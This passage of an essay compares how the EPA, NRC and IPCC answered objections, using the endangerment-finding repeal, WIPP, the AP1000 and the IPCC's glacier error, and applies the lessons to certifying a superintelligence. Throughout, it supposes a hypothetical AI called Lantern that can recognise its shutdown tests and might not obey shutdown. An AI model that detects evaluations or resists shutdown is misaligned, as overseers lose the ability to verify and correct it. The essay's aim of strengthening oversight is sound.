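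Meanwhile, a separate lawsuit was damaging the report. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, argued that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and balanced membership. A timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP) shows that the department released the advisory group's records only in January 2026, nearly four months after the comment period closed. On 30 January a federal judge declared that the department had violated the law. Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026) reports that the Environmental Defense Fund used the new records in supplemental comments that month. Without the lawsuit, the records would probably have stayed secret until after the decision.

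The EPA announced the repeal on 12 February 2026 without the scientific argument. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) quotes a footnote in which the agency wrote that it would not rely on the Energy Department report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". In response to the National Academies' assessment, the EPA called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis within the NAS's purview", and said its reading of the law meant it could not "resolve remaining scientific controversies" in this rule. This made 135 pages of scientific criticism from the government's advisers irrelevant to the decision.

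Its legal case has several parts:

- The relevant section of the Act covers only pollution that causes harm through local or regional exposure, such as smog, and greenhouse gases act globally.
- New American vehicles are too small a source to count as contributing to the danger.
- The agency should have considered the cost and effectiveness of regulation before making any finding, instead of deciding on the danger first.
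- Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.
- Even if the agency has the power to regulate, doing so would be futile, because eliminating all vehicle emissions would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error.

The EPA said that any one of the main legal grounds would be enough to support the repeal, and offered futility as a fallback ground in case they all fail. Its abstract of the final rule, as copied in a public database, describes the rule as "not finalizing the additional bases for repeal".

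### Did the duty to respond work?

The EPA dropped the repeal's scientific rationale between the proposal and the final rule, and the duty to respond was probably part of the reason. If the agency had relied on the Energy Department report, it would have had to publish answers to hundreds of scientists and defend those answers in court. Dessler thinks the report was left out because the government "couldn't defend it in court". Harvard EELP's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* reaches much the same conclusion but gives two causes, the strong scientific opposition and the ruling against the working group. The EPA's footnote mentions only commenters, but the agency had an obvious reason not to mention another department's loss in court. The two causes are hard to separate because some of the same organisations were behind both the comments and the lawsuit.

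The less flattering reading is that the EPA avoided the objections by making them immaterial. Once it claimed that the law forbade it to regulate greenhouse gases, no evidence of harm to people's health could change the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* goes further and accuses the EPA of "cloaking" scientific claims as statutory ones to escape the requirement for evidence. The group is suing over the repeal, but the rule itself gives the accusation some support. Kranz and colleagues point out that the EPA still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter.

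Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* (2026) also describes the EPA as having backtracked on the science to rely on legal grounds. The legal argument was in the proposal from the beginning, so the agency did not invent it to escape its critics. It kept the legal argument, which scientists could not attack, and dropped the scientific one, as most lawyers would have advised.

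Both readings are correct, but the less flattering one matters more for a certifying body. The comments improved the published reasons by getting a poor report removed from them, but the decision stayed the same. In the earlier probability example, a body that behaved this way would publish fewer bad arguments but approve just as many dangerous projects.

By changing the basis for its decision, the EPA gave up judicial deference on the issue that now decides the case. It also has to explain why its reading of the Act differs from the one the Supreme Court adopted in 2007, when the Court called the definition of an air pollutant "sweeping" and "unambiguous". But the EPA also stands to gain more, because if the courts accept that the Act never covered climate change, later administrations could not restore the finding under it, however strong the evidence of harm became.

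A certifying body could treat the engineer in the Lantern example the same way. After she had shown that Lantern could recognise the shutdown tests, the body could still issue the certificate by interpreting "controllable" to mean only that the operators have a working command to send. Its decision would then no longer depend on whether Lantern would obey the command, so the body wouldn't have to answer her objection.

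A rule requiring fresh comments on any new ground would not have applied to the EPA, because its legal ground was not new. The statute should instead define "controllable" itself and forbid the body from certifying a system without a scientific finding that it meets the definition. The body should also have to answer every objection that was significant under any ground it proposed, including grounds it later abandoned. In the climate case, this would have required the EPA to publish a written reply to the National Academies.

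The published record did have some value because anyone could use it to check the claimed savings from the repeal. Trump announced that the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion, but Guillén and Chemnick found almost $1.5 trillion of costs, mostly for fuel, repairs and insurance, in the analysis that the EPA had to publish. Under some other assumptions in the analysis, such as cheaper fuel, the savings exceeded the costs.

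### The litigation so far

Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first challenge on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA published the repeal. Eighteen young people, an electric-vehicle trade group, a union and a coalition of states led by Massachusetts filed other challenges. West Virginia and 24 other states asked to help defend the repeal. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*).

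Many of the challengers object that the EPA never let the public comment on the modelling behind its futility argument. The modelling first appeared in the final rule. The docket in Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) lists four petitions asking the agency to reconsider and hold a new comment period on it. The complaint looks strong, since the Energy Department lost its boiler rule partly for the same reason. But a win on this point would remove only the EPA's fallback argument and leave its reading of the statute intact.

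The challengers also question when the EPA wrote its answers. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, the agency's page for the final rule, lists a response-to-comments document dated February 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, the agency finished this document after it announced the decision. The challengers want the court to see the version that existed on the day of the announcement and two supplemental comments they think the EPA wrongly left out of the record. The dispute is trivial if the EPA changed only the formatting after the announcement, but if it was still writing important answers, it made its decision before it finished considering the objections. A certifying body could avoid this problem by publishing a fixed version of its answers a few weeks before it votes.

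On 5 October 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues. The youth challengers had asked for the suspension on constitutional and religious grounds, and the court found they had not met its "stringent" requirements. Our Children's Trust, which represents the challengers, stresses in *Venner v. EPA* that the judges did not rule on the merits. The court also refused to pause the case for the reconsideration petitions and left the dispute over the record to the judges who will hear the main arguments. The parties have 30 days to propose a format for their briefs.

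So the repeal has been in force for nearly six months, and no judge has yet decided whether the EPA answered its critics properly.

### Nuclear waste in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a set of rooms that the Department of Energy has dug about 650 metres down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It holds tools, clothing, sludge and other waste from nuclear weapons work that is contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. Salt moves slowly under pressure, so it should eventually close around the waste and seal it in. Congress assigned the EPA to decide whether the repository met the government's disposal standards, and the EPA certified it by rulemaking in May 1998.

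The certificate did not promise that nothing would escape for 10,000 years. For each radioactive substance *i*, the standards set a release limit *L*ᵢ. If *Q*ᵢ is the amount that reaches the surroundings over the period, the total release is

*R* = Σ *Q*ᵢ / *L*ᵢ

The Energy Department had to show that the probability of *R* exceeding 1 was below one in 10, and that the probability of *R* exceeding 10 was below one in 1,000. A numerical standard like this is a much better target for objections than a word like "safe", because a critic can show exactly how a changed assumption would affect the result. A certificate for a superintelligence could set the same kind of limits, though nobody yet has a credible way to calculate the probabilities.

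The waste is most likely to escape through a hole drilled in the distant future by someone who doesn't know the waste is there. The region has oil, gas and potash, so much of the dispute in 1998 was about drilling. Among the most expert critics was the Environmental Evaluation Group, scientists whom the Energy Department funded but New Mexico used as an independent check. The group pointed out that some drillers use compressed air instead of heavy mud. Air holds back less pressure, so gas from the decaying waste could blow more waste up the hole. The EPA studied this separately and concluded that air drilling was not common in the area.

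Other critics worried about oil companies injecting water to push out oil. In 1991 injected water had apparently travelled a long way through salt beds elsewhere in New Mexico and flooded another company's well. The EPA investigated how operators build and run injection wells near the repository and judged the danger there to be low. Before proposing the certificate, the EPA had also made the Energy Department repeat its main calculation with values the EPA chose. The predicted releases rose but stayed within the limits.

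The EPA published its replies with the certificate and attached conditions. Weapons sites could not ship waste until the EPA had approved their methods for identifying what was in it. The department also had to seal filled sections of the repository with a specified concrete barrier. In 2014 the EPA changed the required material from concrete to crushed salt through another rulemaking. The department had argued that salt would be cheaper and would still work, and the EPA agreed after checking the calculations. Someone who reads only the 1998 certificate would therefore be wrong about which barrier is required.

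In 1997 the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's criteria for the decision, and lawsuits by New Mexico's attorney general and citizens' groups failed to overturn the certification itself. An old injunction in a separate trial-court case kept the repository closed until March 1999, when the judge lifted it and the first shipment arrived.

The EPA must decide every five years whether the repository still complies, and it recertified the plant in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. The 1998 certification relied on an estimate, based on the previous century of drilling in the region, that future drillers would make about 47 holes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. An oil boom followed, and the Energy Department used about 99 in the calculations it submitted for review in 2019. The predicted releases still met the standards, but the estimated rate had more than doubled in about two decades, so a 10,000-year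 forecast of drilling deserves very little confidence. The EPA couldn't have corrected the figure by answering comments in 1998, because the boom hadn't happened yet.

Congress exempted these renewals from rulemaking and judicial review. The EPA still accepts comments and publishes replies, but nobody can sue over a poor reply. A legislature that sets expiry dates for AI certificates should not copy the exemption, because an AI system could change much more between reviews than a salt bed does.

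### The release of 2014

On 14 February 2014, a drum burst in one of the underground rooms. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. The usual absorbent was a mineral litter, which doesn't react with nitrates, but a laboratory procedure had specified an organic one. The mixture heated up until the drum failed. About 20 workers tested positive for small amounts of radioactive contamination, and a little plutonium and americium reached the surface through leaks in the ventilation system. The repository received no waste for more than three years.

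The accident did not prove the 1998 certificate false. The containment standard applies to what happens after the Energy Department closes the repository, which was still open in 2014. Other rules limit radiation doses during operation, and the EPA found that doses outside the site were well below those limits. The release also came through a ventilation shaft that will no longer exist once the site is sealed.

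But the people who lived nearby probably did not care much about this distinction. Experts had argued at length about drilling in the year 8000, but cat litter caused a leak less than 15 years after the repository opened. A commenter who had warned in 1998 that a laboratory might pack the wrong absorbent would have had trouble getting a useful answer. The EPA could have correctly called the warning legally immaterial, since it was about operations and the certificate was about the next 10,000 years.

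A certificate for Lantern could have the same gap. Lantern might obey every shutdown command and still do great harm because a contractor connected it to the wrong system. The certifying body should therefore have to identify who is responsible for each danger outside its certificate and pass the relevant objections to them.

### The AP1000 and John Ma's objection

The AP1000 is a nuclear reactor made by Westinghouse. The NRC first approved its design in 2006 and approved an amended version in December 2011. The NRC approves standard designs by rule, so it has to take public comments and answer them. Approval also largely settles the design's safety for every plant that uses it, so opponents can't easily raise the same issue again when a company applies to build one.

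One of the main changes was to the shield building, the outer structure around the steel vessel that contains the reactor. The shield building protects the vessel from tornadoes, earthquakes and aircraft, and holds up a large tank of emergency cooling water. Westinghouse proposed to build much of the building from modules with concrete between two steel plates. In 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that it had not shown the design was strong enough, and the company revised the design and ran more tests.

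John Ma, an NRC structural engineer who had led the review of the shield building, was still not satisfied. In November 2010 he filed a non-concurrence, a formal statement by an employee who disagrees with a document the agency is about to approve. Some test pieces had failed suddenly when pushed across the thickness of the wall, which engineers call brittle failure. A ductile wall bends as it starts to give way and passes some of the load to the parts around it. Ma compared the shield to a glass cup and argued that the NRC should require ductility throughout, because a real earthquake or impact could exceed the forces in the calculations.

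Ma's managers and colleagues replied in writing that Westinghouse would use the brittle type of module only where the expected forces were well below its strength, and a more ductile type where stress was greatest. They did not deny that the test pieces had been brittle, so the disagreement was about whether a large margin of strength can replace ductility. Ma thought it could not, because the margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the forces. His colleagues thought the overall design gave reasonable assurance of safety, and the NRC's advisory committee of outside reactor experts also accepted the design.

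The NRC published Ma's statement together with the replies, which is close to the best practice for a certifying body. Ma was an insider who had seen all the evidence and knew the subject better than almost any member of the public could, and his objection went into the file under his own name. Carlin's experience at the EPA shows how easily a manager can keep such an objection off the record when no formal procedure exists. A law on superintelligence should give a right of non-concurrence to the certifying body's staff and to the developer's engineers, who will often be the first to notice a problem.

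Publication also let people outside the agency take up the objection. In March 2011, Ed Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, cited it in a letter asking the NRC not to approve the design until it had resolved the problem. Members of the public also commented on the shield building, and the agency answered them when it issued the rule. Ma had made the commissioners look at the issue, but all five voted to approve the design.

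It isn't clear who was right. Ma's rule is more cautious, and engineers have good reasons to prefer structures that give a warning before they fail. But he was nearly alone among the specialists who had reviewed the design, and his colleagues had a specific answer to his main point. The decision would look very different if most structural engineers had agreed with him, but published objections and replies don't show how many experts hold each view. The NRC could have asked a larger group of outside engineers to read the exchange and vote on it.

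In Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. NRC (2013), environmental groups challenged the design rule and the licences for two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They argued that the NRC should have updated its environmental studies to reflect what its own task force had learned from the 2011 Fukushima accident. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC because the groups had not explained specifically enough how the task force's findings changed the environmental risks at Vogtle.

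The court did not decide whether the shield building was too brittle, so the government's victory provides no evidence about the quality of its answer to Ma. The same problem can arise whenever someone cites a court win in support of a certificate, because the lawyers choose which objections to bring and may leave out the one that worries engineers most.

The two Vogtle reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. Their shield buildings have not failed, but a strong earthquake is unlikely to have tested them yet. If an earthquake strong enough to test Ma's objection hits the site once in 10,000 years on average, the chance of one in the slightly more than three years since the first reactor began operating is about 0.03%, so even a dangerously brittle building would almost certainly still be standing.

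### What three chosen cases cannot show

These cases are well known because the disputes were large and the agencies kept unusually full records, so they likely show the duty to respond at its best. The duty could easily look less effective in a study of weaker agencies or of findings that nobody challenged.

The three original findings are also weak evidence of how often such findings turn out to be wrong. No later evidence has shown any of them to be mistaken. But even if they were a random sample, zero errors in three cases would be compatible with an error rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, because a process with that error rate would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time. Two of the three have also barely been tested, since WIPP has held waste for less than 0.3% of the 10,000 years and the Vogtle shields would be tested only by an earthquake that may never happen.

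These decisions also can't be compared with versions in which the agency did not have to answer its critics. The EPA might have studied air drilling anyway, because its staff were careful, and the NRC had its own reasons to examine a wall that its lead reviewer distrusted. The clearest change between a proposal and a final decision is the removal of the Energy Department report in 2026, but a lawsuit under a different law had discredited the report at almost the same time.

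Most importantly, none of the three findings includes an objection that the agency answered, rejected and later had to admit was right. That is the case a certifying body should fear most. To find examples, researchers would have to start from disasters and check whether anyone had warned of them in writing, but that search would miss the warnings that turned out to be wrong. To avoid this bias, they would need to follow every significant objection to a large set of findings for decades and count how many of the rejected ones proved correct.

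The physical systems in these cases were also easier to test than a superintelligence would be. A salt bed behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, and a concrete wall cannot learn which forces engineers plan to apply. The records of WIPP and the AP1000 contain no real equivalent of the engineer's objection to the Lantern tests.

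## The IPCC's published record of comments and replies

The IPCC's records contain a clear example, about glaciers in the Himalayas, of an objection that the IPCC dismissed and later had to accept. None of the three American findings included such an objection. The IPCC's experience is also relevant because no court makes it answer its critics, and a certifying body created by treaty would probably be in the same position.

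The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists, called lead authors, write each major report in three volumes, on the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. Each volume has a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Paul Edwards (2022), in *Peer Review*, calls the review of these reports "the most extensive, open and inclusive in the history of science". He was a lead author of the sixth assessment, so he has some stake in that verdict, but he is frank about what went wrong.

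### How the review works

The review runs in this order:

1. Outside experts comment on the first full draft. The IPCC's rules of procedure (2013) normally give them eight weeks, and the IPCC accepts nearly anyone who registers as an expert.
2. The authors revise the draft and send it to experts and governments, along with a draft of the summary.
3. The authors write a reply to every comment from both rounds. If they reject a comment, they have to explain why.
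4. Review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the same material, check that the authors gave all substantive comments proper consideration. They then submit a written report.
5. Government delegates approve the summary line by line, and accept the chapters without going through them in that detail.
6. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.

US agencies can ignore a comment that fails the test of significance, but IPCC authors have to answer every comment. In an IPCC file of comments on Chapter 1 of the 2022 volume on limiting climate change, one reviewer entered a smiley face and the authors replied "Noted". Because nobody sorts the comments first, the authors can't avoid answering an awkward objection by calling it insignificant. The drawback is that a fundamental criticism gets the same small box in a spreadsheet as a trivial comment.

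Journal reviewers can recommend rejecting a paper, but IPCC reviewers can only recommend changes, which may include removing a statement or a whole topic. Governments have more power than other reviewers because they approve the summary by consensus. A determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the wording changes, though consensus also limits what any one country can add.

Nobody can sue the IPCC over a poor reply, and the replies have no official standing. According to the IPCC's *Downloads* page for the 2022 volume, the drafts, comments and replies "are not the results of the assessment" and may not be cited as such. A US agency has to defend its rule in court with the replies it published and can lose the rule over a careless one, whereas an IPCC author faces very few consequences for a careless reply.

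A US agency has to answer significant comments by the time it issues the rule, whereas the IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until governments have accepted the report and publishes the replies only afterwards. During the review, a reviewer can ask to see other people's comments but has no right under the rules to see the authors' replies while there is still time to dispute them. A certifying body that copied this timetable would breach the duty to respond, because its answers would come after the certificate.

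### The dispute over Chapter 8

The IPCC created review editors after a dispute about a chapter of its second assessment. At a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, governments argued over how strongly the report should attribute climate change to people. Saudi Arabia and some other oil producers wanted weaker wording. The delegates agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". This was the first time the IPCC had judged a human cause more likely than not.

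After the meeting, Ben Santer, who led the writing of Chapter 8, put the agreed sentence into the chapter. When the report came out in 1996, the physicist Frederick Seitz and others accused the IPCC of deception and of corrupting peer review. Edwards considers the charges demonstrably untrue, because the governments had agreed to the change. But the IPCC's rules did not make clear how the review should end, so critics could make an honest late revision look like tampering. In 1999 the IPCC revised the rules and added review editors.

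The EPA now faces a similar complaint, that it finished its replies after announcing the repeal of the endangerment finding. A certifying body could avoid both disputes by setting a fixed closing date and publishing a list of every later change. The IPCC now has a similar rule. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make only minor edits and changes that bring it into line with the summary, and they must list the changes made to match the summary in writing. It is strange to correct the chapter to match the summary, since the chapter contains the evidence and the summary contains the wording that governments negotiated. If a certificate and its safety case disagreed, the certifying body should have to change the certificate.

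Each chapter normally has two to four review editors. They advise the authors on controversial issues and make sure that the text reflects genuine disagreements. Where experts still differ significantly, the review editors have to ensure that an annex describes the differences. Lead authors also have to record any scientifically valid view that they can't reconcile with the consensus. This last requirement is close to the rule on opposing views that the White House removed from American environmental law in 2025, and it would suit a certificate that depends on scientific agreement.

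Review editors can't overrule the authors, who keep responsibility for the text. Their independence is also limited, because the committee that selects the authors also selects the review editors, and one of the committee's own members normally serves as one. This may be good enough for climate reports, but a review editor for a superintelligence certificate should come from outside the certifying body and have the power to withhold the certificate until the authors have dealt with an objection.

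### What answering the comments was like

The fourth assessment, published in 2007, drew more than 90,000 comments. The sixth drew about 78,000 on its first volume, 62,418 on its second and 59,212 on its third, or nearly 200,000 in all. The first volume drew about 333 comments for each of its 234 lead authors, who were volunteers with other jobs.

About 30% of those authors were new to the IPCC, including Edwards, who writes that the effort came as "a very rude shock". Staff needed about four months to format and send out the first draft, wait for the eight-week comment period and compile the comments. The authors kept rewriting in the meantime, so the comments referred to pages and lines that no longer existed. They had to move back and forth between the spreadsheet of comments, the old draft and the current one. Many comments cited publications that the authors had not yet read.

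Despite the confusion, Edwards thinks the review "dramatically improved the draft and extended its evidence base". He is judging his own chapter, but he saw the text before and after. He also gives the best support in the IPCC's record for letting anyone object. Some of the most active reviewers had no scientific affiliation and had published only blog posts, yet they occasionally found significant errors. Allowing only qualified experts to object would have excluded them, and might also exclude the unknown engineer who had studied the Lantern tests.

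The review editors were a weaker safeguard than the rules suggest. Edwards's chapter had three, and he describes one as exceptionally diligent and the other two as less so. They had to check thousands of replies about a highly technical, 100,000-word chapter in their spare time. Near the end, the IPCC's staff went back through both rounds and made the authors answer any comments they had missed, which ensured that every comment had a reply but not that the replies were good.

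A reviewer from Climate Analytics, a research institute, criticised how a draft of the 2022 volume used the idea of net zero, the point at which removals of greenhouse gases balance emissions. He called its net-zero dates for regions and sectors "just outright dangerous to present to policy makers" and asked the authors to separate cuts in emissions from removals. The reply in the IPCC's file for Chapter 3 was "Noted", followed by a statement that the authors had substantially revised the text in response to comments. A reader can't tell from this reply whether they made the changes he wanted or ignored him.

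### The glacier that would vanish by 2035

The fourth assessment's chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article.

Reviewers questioned the passage before publication. One pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear by 2035 if, as the next sentence stated, they would shrink to a fifth of their area by then. The Japanese government asked how confident the authors were. Another reviewer cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The authors replied to these comments, in one case saying that they had been unable to get the papers. None of the comments proved the date wrong, but each was a good reason to check its source, and a check would have shown that the date had almost no scientific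 support.

The claim stayed in the published chapter. The IPCC expressed regret for it in January 2010, nearly three years later, after glaciologists pointed out that such thick ice could not melt so quickly. The mistake was small for a report of that size, and it did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers. But it is a clear case of a body answering sensible objections and publishing the error anyway.

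The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Edwards reports that the council's 2010 review judged the peer-review process essentially sound but warned that authors under time pressure might not give some comments enough attention. He adds that this matches his experience more than a decade later.

The council urged review editors to use their full authority. It also recommended that they identify the most important issues, and that authors answer those in detail, answer other comments briefly and skip purely editorial ones. This would have brought the IPCC closer to the American test of significance, but in the sixth assessment, authors still had to answer every comment.

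The council's approach is better for a certifying body, as long as the body also publishes a short answer to each objection it considers minor. If authors spend as long replying to comments about punctuation as to comments about glaciers, they will have less time to check sources. Someone else should decide which objections are minor, because authors are the people most likely to underestimate an objection to their own work.

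### Four ways to turn away an objection

The glacier authors seem to have been careless. The review of the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which drew 40,001 comments, shows a more deliberate kind of failure. Many of the critical comments were about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which involves burning crops or wood for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Because the crops and trees took that carbon dioxide from the air as they grew, the process can remove it from the atmosphere.

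In 2018 BECCS had barely got beyond demonstration projects. But the computer models behind the report, which calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, relied on it to remove an average of 550 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. One reviewer compared this reliance to a belief in "fairy dust". Reviewers also objected that some scenarios would need 25% to 46% of the world's arable land.

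Hansson, Anshelm and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process*, read all 717 comments that mentioned BECCS in the review of the summary and two chapters. The authors usually accepted the point and reported that they had changed the text, often by adding a caveat. When they did turn a criticism away, they tended to do it in one of four ways:

| Kind of boundary work | What reviewers asked for | How the authors replied |
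|---|---|---|
| Limited scope or capacity | A clearer account of how large-scale BECCS would compete for land | The issue was important but outside the report's scope, and another report would cover land use in 2019 |
| Restricted mandate | A sharper statement of the limits on large-scale BECCS | "Qualifying the constraints would be perceived as policy prescriptive and judgmental" |
| What counts as legitimate science | Coverage of other ways to remove carbon dioxide, such as restoring ecosystems | The omission was a flaw, but the modelling studies they were assessing did not include those methods |
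| Relativising uncertainty | A statement that BECCS was untested at scale | This was true, but it was also true of many other removal methods |

Each of these replies is reasonable to some extent. The IPCC does have to avoid prescribing policy, and no report can cover everything. Edwards admits that he sometimes used the argument about policy himself, although he resisted it when others did. But together the replies barely addressed the reviewers' central criticism, that the report presented BECCS as workable on an enormous scale. The authors never explicitly answered the charge of bias, and they did not reply to some of the harshest general criticisms of one chapter, although they were required to answer every comment.

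The review format probably made this worse. Reviewers attach their comments to a page and line, which works well for a wrong number or a missing reference. An objection to the whole approach doesn't belong to any one line, and no single edit would resolve it. Edwards thinks authors may dismiss such objections unless a sizeable group supports them. A certifying body should therefore accept objections to the safety case as a whole and answer them in a separate document.

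Hansson and colleagues did not count how many objections the authors turned away, so their work can't show how common boundary work is. They also did not check whether the authors had made the changes they reported. They think the report treated BECCS too favourably, so a more sympathetic reader might have classified some replies as fair answers. Hansson and colleagues give the comment numbers, so anyone who doubts their reading can look up the exchanges.

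A certifying body could use all four replies on the engineer who found that Lantern could recognise its shutdown tests. It could tell her that:

- a later review would examine the test design;
- its mandate did not allow it to speculate about how Lantern might behave in ordinary use;
- it considered only peer-reviewed studies, and hers was not one;
- every advanced AI system can recognise some of its tests.

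If the last reply is true, it makes the danger worse. The comparison with other methods had some value in the climate report because governments have to choose among imperfect ways of removing carbon dioxide. But a certifying body has to decide whether one system is safe, and it can refuse them all. It should not be able to dismiss an objection by saying that it applies equally to other systems. If it defers an objection to a later review, it should have to wait for that review before issuing the certificate.

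### Governments and their own scientists

Published comments also let outsiders look for patterns across many exchanges. Crippa and Bayer (2026) asked in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* whether IPCC authors favour comments from the government of the country where they work. They examined the summary of the 2022 volume on limiting climate change, which drew 4,954 government comments.

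Crippa and Bayer's research assistants compared the text before and after the review to see which comments had led to changes. Crippa and Bayer then identified the IPCC authors responsible for each passage and the countries where they worked. They excluded some comments, including editorial ones and those that raised several points or covered several passages, which left about 3,600. The IPCC authors had incorporated 31% of these, and 8% had led to a deletion.

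Rich countries have more scientists and may also write better comments, so simply comparing governments' success rates would be misleading. Crippa and Bayer therefore compared comments on the same passage and adjusted for each government's general success rate. They found that a comment was more likely to be accepted when more of the university scientists responsible for the passage worked in that government's country. In their model, the probability of acceptance was 0.43 with no such scientists on the team and 0.63 when about a third of the team were such scientists.

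A third is an unusually large share, since even the United States supplied only about a tenth of the volume's authors. Academics working in Britain made up a more typical 12% of the team for a passage on energy demand, which raised the British government's chance of success by about nine percentage points. Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors who worked outside research, such as ministry officials. They infer that governments don't put direct pressure on authors, and that academics hope for appointments or research funding at home.

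Another explanation is that countries specialise. A country with many experts on a subject will probably supply more of the authors for passages on that subject, and its government can ask other experts at home to help write its comments. Those comments may succeed because they are better. The statistical adjustments account for a country's overall advantage, but not for an advantage on one subject.

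Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment that should have been able to separate these explanations. They showed IPCC authors six invented passages, each with an invented government comment, and randomly varied which country the comment came from. The 167 participants in the main analysis were about five percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect of that size would have taken about 400 participants. Among the 19 who worked outside research, acceptance fell by nearly 20 points, but that group is too small to support a general conclusion.

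Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment removed the conditions that make favouritism possible. Participants decided alone instead of in a team, and had no full report to point to as a justification. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they came up with it after seeing the results. The records therefore provide fairly good evidence that comments from an author's own country do better, but much weaker evidence that favouritism is the reason.

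The certifying body could reduce the risk with little effort by hiding the objector's name from the people who write the reply. This would also help with another problem Edwards noticed, that author teams may give more weight to comments from famous scientists. A clerk could still verify who each objector was. The writers would sometimes guess the name, especially in a small field, so the body should also stop anyone from answering objections about a company that used to employ them or might soon.

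### Comments that may be missing

All this research assumes that the published files are complete. Simon Robertson, a lead author of a chapter in the 2022 volume, claims that the public file for his chapter is not. In a July 2026 post to an online research group (Robertson, 2026), he wrote that it lacked comments by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, who was a vice-chair of the working group that produced the volume. He had earlier criticised the IPCC, in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Robertson, 2025), for relying on climate-policy models whose workings outsiders can't fully inspect.

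Robertson says the chapter team received her comments on the first draft and wrote replies to them. He posted a spreadsheet he had taken from the IPCC's internal system while he was an author, alongside a copy of the public file he had downloaded in January 2026. He calls the public version "selectively altered" and puts "processing error" in quotation marks.

The claim rests on the word and files of Robertson, a strong critic of the IPCC. His post includes no explanation from the organisation, and there could be an innocent reason for the gap. The claim should be easy to test, because anyone can compare the two files and Ürge-Vorsatz can confirm what she submitted.

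If he is right, the public file alone would not have revealed the problem. A skipped comment number doesn't prove that anything is missing, because consecutive comments from one reviewer in the Chapter 1 file are numbered 430, 432, 434 and 436. Robertson could make the comparison only because he had taken part in the process and kept a copy.

A certifying body could prevent this by giving each objector a numbered receipt and publishing the full list of numbers on the day the comment period closes. Objectors could then check that their comments were on the list. If the body had to withhold an objection because it contained dangerous information, it could publish the number with a note that the text was secret.

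### The cost of publishing late

These failures took years to become public. The IPCC admitted the glacier error nearly three years after publication. Hansson and colleagues published their study two and a half years after the IPCC finished the 1.5°C report. Crippa and Bayer's working paper came out almost four years after governments approved the summary it examined, and Robertson's post came out more than four years after that approval.

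In the glacier case, glaciologists discovered the error because they recognised that the date was physically impossible, not because of the published comments. The comments were still useful as evidence of how the review had failed, because they showed that the authors had missed several chances to catch the error. Knowing that their replies would become public may also have made authors more careful from the start, although we can't tell from the IPCC's records how many errors this prevented.

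In 2011, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report an error. If the authors deny it, the IPCC can refer the claim to a small review group and then to a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If the authors accept the error but there is no agreement on a correction, the IPCC may publish a "Contested Erratum" that explains the dispute.

The procedure covers only mistakes of fact that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, not new evidence or differences of opinion. The glacier date would have qualified, but the argument about BECCS probably would not. A certificate for a superintelligence would need a wider procedure, because the most alarming evidence might come from an experiment run after the certificate was issued.

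The IPCC can tolerate slow corrections because it writes a new assessment every six or seven years, and the next authors can fix earlier mistakes. A certifying body may not get another chance, so it should publish its draft replies at least two months before it decides and let objectors respond to any reply that rejects their objection. The engineer would then have time to point out that the body had answered a different question from the one she asked.

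## Experiments on accountability, rebuttal and trust

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself accountability. They can test its effect by randomly choosing which people will have to justify their views to someone and comparing how the two groups think. This is a more direct test than the IPCC's records allow, since those records can't show whether its authors thought harder because outsiders would later read their replies.

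Other researchers have studied whether audiences believe a speaker more after the speaker answers objections. A certifying body needs both kinds of evidence, because an answer can persuade readers without having improved the decision.

### Justifying a view before and after stating it

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They told some participants that their answers were confidential and untraceable. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Within this second group, some learned that their conversation partner was liberal, some that the partner was conservative, and some nothing about the partner's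 views.

Every participant wrote down their thoughts on each issue and rated each policy on scales such as unfair to fair. Half wrote their thoughts before rating the policies and half afterwards, when they had already committed to a position.

Two scorers then graded the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric would score 1. Someone torn between disgust at terrible crimes and fear of executing an innocent person would score 3, and someone who explained how such considerations affect each other might score 5. The average scores were:

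| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
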